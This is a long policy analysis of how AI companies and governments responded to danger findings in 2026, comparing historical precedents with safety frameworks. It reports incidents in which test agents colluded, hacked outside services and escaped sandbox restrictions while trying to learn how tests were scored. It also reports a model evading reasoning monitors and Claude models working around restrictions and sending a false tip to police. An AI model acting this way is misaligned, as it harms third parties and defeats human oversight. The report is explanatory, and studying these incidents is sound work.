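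| Case | Finding | Certainty | Who would be harmed | Rivalry | Outcome | What enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | A bomb might set fire to the air | Low, and calculations soon removed most of the fear | Everyone | Strong | Continued | Nothing |
| Hydrogen bomb | Its power has no natural limit | High | Enemy populations, perhaps everyone | Strong | Expanded | Nothing |
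| Nuclear testing | Fallout spreads worldwide | High for the spread, low for the amount of harm | People everywhere | Strong | Moved underground | A treaty that others could check from a distance |
| Biological weapons | Germs may spread out of control | Moderate | Enemies, the attacker's own troops, perhaps everyone | Strong | The United States stopped, the Soviet Union expanded | A presidential order in the United States, nothing in the Soviet Union |
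| Recombinant DNA | Altered bacteria might cause disease | Low | Laboratory staff and the public | Moderate | Some experiments paused, then resumed under rules | Other scientists, then funders |
| Mirror life | Mirror bacteria might evade natural defences | Moderate | Everyone | Weak | Leading researchers gave up the goal | Mostly their own restraint |
| CFCs | They destroy ozone | High by 1988 | Everyone | Strong | Phased out over several years | A treaty and national laws |
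| 737 MAX | Its software could crash the aircraft | High after the first crash | Passengers and crew | Strong | Flew on after one crash, grounded after two | Aviation regulators |
| Driverless cars | Cars made dangerous mistakes on the road | High | Other road users and passengers | Strong | Cruise closed, Waymo paused freeway rides | State permits |

The losses from stopping are a better guide to what happened than the certainty of the danger. Biologists held back because of a danger that nobody had observed, while Boeing went on delivering aircraft after a crash that killed 189 people. People stopped readily when they had little to lose, as with mirror life. When they had more to lose, they usually stopped only if a treaty or regulator also bound their rivals, or if a substitute made up for the loss. Truman judged that neither was available for the hydrogen bomb, and it went ahead.

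People with the power to enforce a stop won't necessarily use it if they doubt the finding, as the FAA did after the Lion Air crash. Regulators also had that power only within their own country, or over products that entered it. The two cases where treaties restrained rival states for decades were nuclear testing and CFCs. In both, other countries could detect large violations, and the leading states or companies had an acceptable alternative. If governments saw no substitute for superintelligence, a treaty to stop it would lack at least the second of these advantages.

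These cases can disprove sweeping claims more easily than they can support a general rule. Mirror-life researchers gave up their goal before any law required it, so people don't always have to be forced to stop. The 737 MAX shows that even a fatal accident may not stop a company with a close rival. But the cases don't show which condition matters most in getting people to stop, because having little to lose by stopping, facing weak rivalry and acting early often occur together.

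These nine cases also cannot establish how often bad news stops a competitor, since they are well known and were chosen for their differences. Even the number that stopped is debatable, because it depends on whether moving nuclear tests underground or pausing freeway rides counts as stopping. If five of the nine count, and even if the nine had been drawn at random from all such episodes, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 21% and 86%.

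## What have AI companies done when their own systems got out of control?

DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if evidence showed they were harmful. The leading AI companies have made similar promises in documents they call safety frameworks. Each framework lists dangerous abilities that a model might acquire and the safeguards the company will put in place if it does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and the attack seriously tested these promises.

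### What the companies had promised

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its central commitment: the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures cannot keep up.

Under the version that took effect in May 2025, if a model needed stronger protection than Anthropic could provide at once, the company would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It would also monitor new models during training, and if one became as capable as the unprotected model, it would pause training until it had "implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", a set of defences against theft. Missing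 safeguards against misuse by customers would therefore not have triggered this pause.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its own contribution to the risk would be small if another developer reached the same danger level without equivalent protection, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

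Anthropic could also change the standard itself without any outsider's agreement. On 14 May 2025 it dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its security had to stop, and it began applying the standard that same month. It argued, perhaps correctly, that so few employees could steal a model that they did not affect the risk much.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two danger levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development". Besides the hacking skills described earlier, one sign of the Critical level is that AI helps to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI also said it expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, so it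 might change the promise to halt before it applied.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm what the rival has done, announce the change to its requirements, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

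Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires less. For models that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, Google requires safeguards against misuse only for "external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For models that can greatly speed up AI research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use, but not for further development. Only weak security against theft could hold up development, and Google may accept its security as adequate if it matches what rivals use for similar models. If comparable models from other companies have few safeguards, Google treats the extra risk from its own release as probably low.

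### The promise Anthropic took back

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic aims to follow the stricter industry recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

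Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe, and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

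These two promises fit the game theory well. In the 2013 race model, a frontrunner with a large lead can take full precautions, and in a trust dilemma, the best response to a careful rival is to be careful too. But neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, where the pressure to skip precautions is greatest. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations too, but it did not commit to doing so.

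People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

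The documents show a real change, though Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many people remembered. Previously, the company had to pause unless it lowered its standards and publicly gave a rival's conduct as the reason. Now it may continue unless it is clearly ahead or its rivals are demonstrably safe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up hard commitments, but that doing so openly is better than "silently breaking them later".

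Anthropic (2026) also blamed inconclusive evidence. It said its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and by the time slower laboratory trials finished, more powerful models had appeared. This uncertainty left Anthropic with a weak case for asking others to act, a problem similar to that of the German students who did not know where the danger began.

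| Framework | What a bad result can stop | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Training of equally capable models, until security is adequate | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival is careless |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Development, if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are safer | It determines whether the promise to delay applies |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Development at the Critical level, until OpenAI specifies safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards but must stay stricter than the rival |
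| Google, April 2026 | Release and some internal use, or development if security is inadequate | It helps to determine what risk Google accepts |

### July and August: OpenAI stops part of its training

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents it was testing were attacking Hugging Face, and it moved to shut them down. METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. That month, staff from several AI companies signed a joint statement asking for a slower pace.

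According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running its best models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed each project before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release.

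On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it described these events on 18 August. OpenAI wrote in its post *Pacing our model development*, "This is not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt is debatable. It wrote stricter security rules, let Astra work that met them continue, and kept a significant number of other projects paused. This fits a clause that requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards. It is also "patch and continue", since development as a whole never stopped. Both are accurate because OpenAI decides for itself which safeguards are enough.

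OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new permanent monitoring may slow research more than the two-week pause did. If the system flags a likely serious breach and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. A company that had a fixed amount of computing power and monitored everything it ran would have about 83% left for other work, which over a year is equivalent to stopping research for almost nine weeks. The actual loss is smaller because OpenAI does not monitor everything this way and can buy more chips.

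Other research continued quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. The two-week pause had just ended, and the largest run was still on hold. More experiments do not necessarily mean more progress, but this is an example of how a company can slow its training without slowing its research.

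Anthropic did not follow OpenAI at first. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said its most capable models needed no pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At that point, the attack could still be seen as OpenAI's problem.

### September: four endorsements and a second escape

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

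OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly was to defend against other AI, for example by securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). But he also called racing ahead at all costs "absurd", given the stakes. This argument for defense limits how far evidence of danger can slow a company, because each more dangerous model makes it seem more urgent to build a better one to defend against it.

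On 12 September, Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. He wrote that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and that Anthropic had experienced similar but less severe incidents. He feared a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

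Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay the same day. But they could do so without stopping anything, because pacing, as Amodei defined it, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Berkowitz pointed out that they had not yet shown that they agreed on what "slow" meant.

Eight days later, another OpenAI agent got out. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, Kahn (2026) reports that the agent was taking a test that required it to search for information without internet access. It found a gap in the restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. The harm appears to have been small, but OpenAI had announced its improved defences only a month earlier. By then, it had also acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before the July shutdown, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

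OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Micah Carroll, who leads its preparations for self-improving AI, said, "All inference for our most capable models remains stopped", meaning that OpenAI was not running them at all. The company said it would resume training after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further. The stoppage lasted until 1 October, at most 11 days after the escape.

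The second stop covered more than the first, although the incident behind it did far less damage. One explanation is that a fault that returns after a repair is more informative about the system than a single failure. OpenAI was also under much closer public scrutiny by September, so the wider stop does not prove that it had become more pessimistic about control.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports (2026), OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

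### October and November: Anthropic delays a model

Anthropic then disclosed more incidents of its own in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. It reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, according to Fortune, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

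On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei stressed that the decision was not a response to an incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred.

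As a second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The company calls this an experiment. Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, along with shared safety standards.

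| Response | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Cost | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | The Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for release | Two weeks | Delayed research | Other research and products |
| OpenAI, August | The attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | The largest reinforcement learning run and projects below the new security standard | Still on hold on 18 August | Delayed research and roughly 20% extra computing for monitored work | Smaller runs and projects that met the standard |
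| OpenAI, September | A second escape | Training and running of its most capable models | Until 1 October | Up to 11 days of work on those models | Training resumed |
| Anthropic, October | Unintended actions on real websites | Live internet access in internal evaluations | Announced without an end date | Less realistic tests | Evaluations without live access |
| Anthropic, November | A decision to raise its standards | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Part of its lead | Other research and development |
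| Anthropic, from November | Concern about self-improving AI | Use of new frontier models for capability research | 14 days per model | Slower research | Use of older models |

These are two companies' accounts of their own conduct. Hassabis and Musk endorsed pacing in short posts without naming a training run, a date or a cost, so the posts are not evidence that Google or SpaceXAI delayed anything. Zuckerberg resisted a coordinated slowdown at Meta. On Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. A report of a hold at any of these companies would need to name the training run, date and cost before it could count as a slowdown.

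### Did any of this slow the race?

The companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The index measures the share of real freelance projects on which judges rate an AI agent's work at least as highly as a human professional's. Anthropic's September model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored about 21%.

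OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, although some of its own tests had raised concerns about control. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. However, it took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks.

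Spending continued too. Xinhua reported in November that quarterly revenue at Nvidia, which makes most of its money from data-centre chips, had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. OpenAI's assurance in August that its products would not pause suggests it expected customers to worry about a slowdown.

The November releases show that the September endorsements were not evidence that a slowdown had already happened. But none of this proves that pacing failed. Companies order chips long in advance, and they may have trained most of the November models before they changed their plans. A delay to pretraining in November would affect the models of 2027.

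A deliberate delay is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in release times. Suppose three companies each release a leading model every 13 weeks on average, and the gaps vary with a standard deviation of four weeks. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 31% of them will be at least two weeks longer than average by chance, and about 7% will be at least six weeks longer. With 12 gaps a year among the three companies, we should expect almost one six-week delay a year even if nobody is trying to slow down. But if one company's next four gaps averaged six weeks longer than usual, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because the probability of an average that long would be roughly one in 700.

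One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them check the schedule from before the decision, how the company used the reserved chips during the six weeks, and whether it later made up the lost time with a larger or faster run. A company could also make its next pause easier to verify by publishing the planned date of a run before delaying it.

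Delaying a run matters mainly for how much it slows the growth of dangerous abilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would set those abilities back by a median of only two or three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay, because research and development continue in the meantime. Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the setback.

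Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months and the delay set back all its work equally, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. If Lifland is right and the company loses about two and a half days of progress, the delay would use up about 3%. Amodei is measuring when the next model arrives, while Lifland is measuring when AI becomes dangerous. Lifland's measure is more relevant to a finding about loss of control, although it depends on an uncertain forecast.

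Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic applied it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait also becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up, because it would keep the newest model out of capability research about 15% of the time if a new model came out every 13 weeks, but half the time if one came out every four weeks.

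Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first of the same two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the one it recommends for everyone. Its framework likewise contains modest promises for Anthropic alone and stricter ones for the industry as a whole. We should expect this behavior from a competitor that takes the danger seriously but fears losing its lead.

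### "We would stop"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the promises to delay in Anthropic's framework, this promise does not depend on what competitors do.

It is hard to think of a finding that would trigger it. The belief that safe AI is possible requires only that some method would work, so the failure of one method cannot refute it. A bad test result shows that Anthropic has not yet made a particular model safe. The Hugging Face attack persuaded Amodei to slow down, but it did not convince him that safety was out of reach. A theorem about programs in general would not show that the particular ones Anthropic builds cannot be made safe.

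The finding would have to cover many methods. For example, several companies might train models in different ways and see the same loss of control each time, and every fix might fail in the next, more capable generation. Even then, a hopeful researcher could point to an untried method.

The promise would be more useful if it committed Anthropic to stopping at a stated level of capability unless outside evaluators accepted its argument that the next model would be safe. The decision to stop would then depend on whether anyone had shown how to build safe AI in time, rather than on whether safe AI is possible, a question that may never have a clear answer.

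Anthropic's written policy covers a more likely situation, in which the company concludes that AI as a whole is creating a high risk but continues because its own models add little to it. The company must then explain its reasoning and get approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees some of its safety decisions.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains why that could be rational. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it stays in front, and a 60% chance if a less careful company leads. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely.

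The same reasoning creates a difficulty for Amodei's promise. If a general finding about control lowered both chances by 50 percentage points, to 30% and 10%, the comparison would still favour continuing. It would favour stopping only if the bad news were specific to Anthropic, or if Anthropic believed that stopping would make others stop too. If nobody could build safe AI, both chances would be zero, and the comparison would favour neither course. Amodei's promise to stop in that case must therefore have another basis, such as a refusal to take part in causing a catastrophe.

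### A race to the top

Amodei thinks one company's example can change what others do, which he calls a "race to the top". A company adopts a responsible practice and gains something from it, such as better recruits, and competitors copy it to avoid losing out. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that after a few do, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He argues that this works best when the company setting the example is at the front of the field, but admits that being in front also speeds up the race.

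He has some evidence. Within months of Anthropic's first framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. OpenAI also followed Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators, though on narrower terms. These practices require some money and staff time and reduce a company's privacy, but they do little to reduce its lead. The sequence of delays is weaker evidence. OpenAI stopped some training in August and Anthropic delayed a model in November, but Amodei said Anthropic was raising its own standards and did not claim to be matching OpenAI.

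Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by competing to build superintelligence, Anthropic encourages others to build it faster as well as to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". Amodei himself accepts that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though less powerfully, so Anthropic could give up some speed and keep part of its influence.

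Their disagreement comes from different views of how hard AI is to control. Amodei thinks careful work can make the risk "very small", and if he is right, spreading good practices quickly may be worth speeding up AI development somewhat. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts that careful engineering will be enough for superintelligence. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

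A finding that the best available safety practices could not control the next generation of models would support Mowshowitz and Lifland. Competitors who copied those practices would all be unsafe, so the only example worth copying would be a company that stopped. Anthropic's framework does not commit it to stopping in a close race.

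## Have governments slowed down in response?

A company that stops in a close race lets its rivals get ahead, but a government can make every company on its territory stop at once. By early December 2026, no major government had done so. The United States and the European Union mostly added oversight, or prepared to add it, while development continued. China called for human control of AI and agreed to talk about incidents. The only policy that deliberately slows anyone's progress is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China, and its main purpose is to keep the United States ahead.

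### The White House: from vetting to an accord

In August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the White House was planning to vet the most capable models before wide release. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought this could in effect slow development. But unless the vetting also covered internal use, it would mainly delay launches.

President Trump showed little interest in going further. In the week after Amodei's September essay, he said on Truth Social that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy (2026) endorsed that view in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). But on 29 September he praised the administration's preference for working with the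 companies instead (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, puts its terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding", and it leaves open the possibility that Congress will later write its terms into law.

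The first deadlines were set on 3 December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have common standards to audit against.

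The Accord's clear strength is that it covers the main American competitors together, so none of them bears the burden of an audit alone. Auditors could also reveal a negative finding that a company would have kept to itself. But none of the reported terms requires a company to stop if its auditor concludes that the company cannot control a model. Meta signed two weeks after Mark Zuckerberg resisted a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that he did not see the Accord as one.

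The name "Super Intelligence" may complicate a future treaty. Trump's executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term for any AI, without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Campaigners have spent a year asking governments to prohibit superintelligence in its usual, much narrower sense. If officials use the same word for a translation app, a treaty that limits "super intelligence" will have to specify which systems it covers.

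### Congress, California and the regulators

Of the proposals before American politicians, Senator Bernie Sanders's would most directly slow advances in AI capability. Berkowitz describes Sanders's push to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal as the extreme alternative to what the companies were offering. In mid-September, 51 days before congressional elections, other members of Congress were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session so they could do something about AI.

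The companies wanted rules too, though milder ones. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would support international methods for deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", ABC News reported.

Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would not have required outside evaluators to be licensed, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

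The clause that mattered most for a negative finding let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the risk was both catastrophic and imminent. Neither a failed safety case nor a theorem about programs in general could meet that test. Even the Hugging Face attack, which did little economic damage, would have been hard to present as proof of an imminent catastrophe.

Six weeks later Amodei outlined a considerably stronger proposal. He wants the government to be able to block a model's internal training and use, as well as its release, if the model poses an "unacceptable risk to the public". Officials would decide through a defined administrative process. An agency could also substantially lengthen the waiting period he proposes for new models. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects endless disputes over particular decisions, because the science of measuring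 these risks is still poor. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

In the meantime, the pressure on companies came from existing law. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*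 (2026).

Lawsuits can slow a company by making carelessness expensive. Suppose an escaped AI agent would cost its developer $1 billion in damages, and a month of extra precautions would cost $50 million. The precautions save the developer money on average if they cut the chance of an escape by more than five percentage points. The threat of damages works well for moderate accidents, but it works badly for a shared catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns and there might be no court left to award damages.

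American AI companies face lawsuits for taking too little care, but they also face legal pressure not to slow down. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the company leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

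### Europe's power over its market

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the three over models on its own market, apart from whatever the Chinese authorities can order. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

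By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month, because their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such testing because the AI Act exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The July attack happened during an evaluation, and a company learns most about whether it can control a model before the model goes on sale. If the exemption covers that stage, the Commission can punish a company for what it sells in Europe but has little power over what it builds in California. Even a successful ban from the European market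 would slow the development of more capable models only by reducing the developer's income or by persuading it that a model it couldn't sell there was not worth training.

### What China said and did

Berkowitz wrote on 13 September that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment". The official reaction to Amodei's essay seemed to support this. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ..." (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

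The ministry was responding to a plan that included much more than a slowdown. Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These objections are to the terms and the person proposing them, so they give little indication of how China would answer a proposal without the chip controls.

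Later events make the claim look too broad. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), President Xi Jinping said during his state visit to Washington, two weeks after the essay, that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. On 26 September the two governments said they had agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, but says analysts valued the working groups it created.

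An incident channel between governments does not slow AI development. Its most obvious use is to stop one government from mistaking another country's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. A government that learned of evidence that advanced AI cannot be controlled could also use the channel to tell a rival quickly, if it chose to share it.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President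 Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not address how capable companies may make AI.

Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on its security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are nearly the opposite of what American supporters of the race tend to expect. Xi gave up little by urging coordination, since he did not announce any limit on Chinese development, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that would restrain the one ahead.

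China's existing rules restrict the content AI systems provide to the public more than they restrict the systems' capabilities. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public any generative AI service that could influence opinion. A national framework on AI safety, revised in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the dangers, but it is non-binding guidance.

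Chinese companies have given no public sign of stopping. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues take this example from critics of a moratorium. No leading Chinese developer is known to have postponed a training run because of the 2026 incidents. Berkowitz was therefore right that nobody in China had called a halt, but Chinese leaders were at least as willing as Trump to talk about losing control of AI.

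The main measures compare as follows:

| Measure | What it reaches | Would it slow capability? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House vetting plan | Wide release of frontier models | Only indirectly | Planned in August |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, audits and boards | Not by its reported terms | Signed, with auditors due by 31 December |
| Sanders's pause | Development of the most advanced AI | Yes | Proposed |
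| Anthropic's October draft | Models posing an imminent catastrophic risk | Only if a court agreed | Anthropic promised revisions |
| California's lawsuit | OpenAI's past conduct | Only by raising the cost of accidents | Filed on 16 November |
| EU AI Act | Models on the European market | Mainly by restricting sales | In force, with investigations expected |
| US–China incident channel | Communication about incidents | No | Agreed in September |
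| US chip controls | Computing power available in China | Yes, in China | Tightened in November |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the others. The United States tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the threats to the improvement in relations. A wider lead makes the race safer only if the frontrunner uses it to take precautions, and so far the American government has not required anyone to do that.

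### Slowing by the length of the lead

Amodei wants both chip controls and a slowdown because he thinks the controls make the slowdown possible. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that any slowdown by democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If democracies slow by more than that lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead and endanger national security.

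A country can delay its AI development only by as much as its lead before a rival catches up, even if it slows down gradually. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and both have been advancing at the same speed. If American companies stop completely while China keeps its present speed, China catches up in nine months. If they continue at half speed, it takes 18 months, and at 90% of full speed, seven and a half years. In every case, by the time China catches up, American companies are nine months behind where they would have been at full speed.

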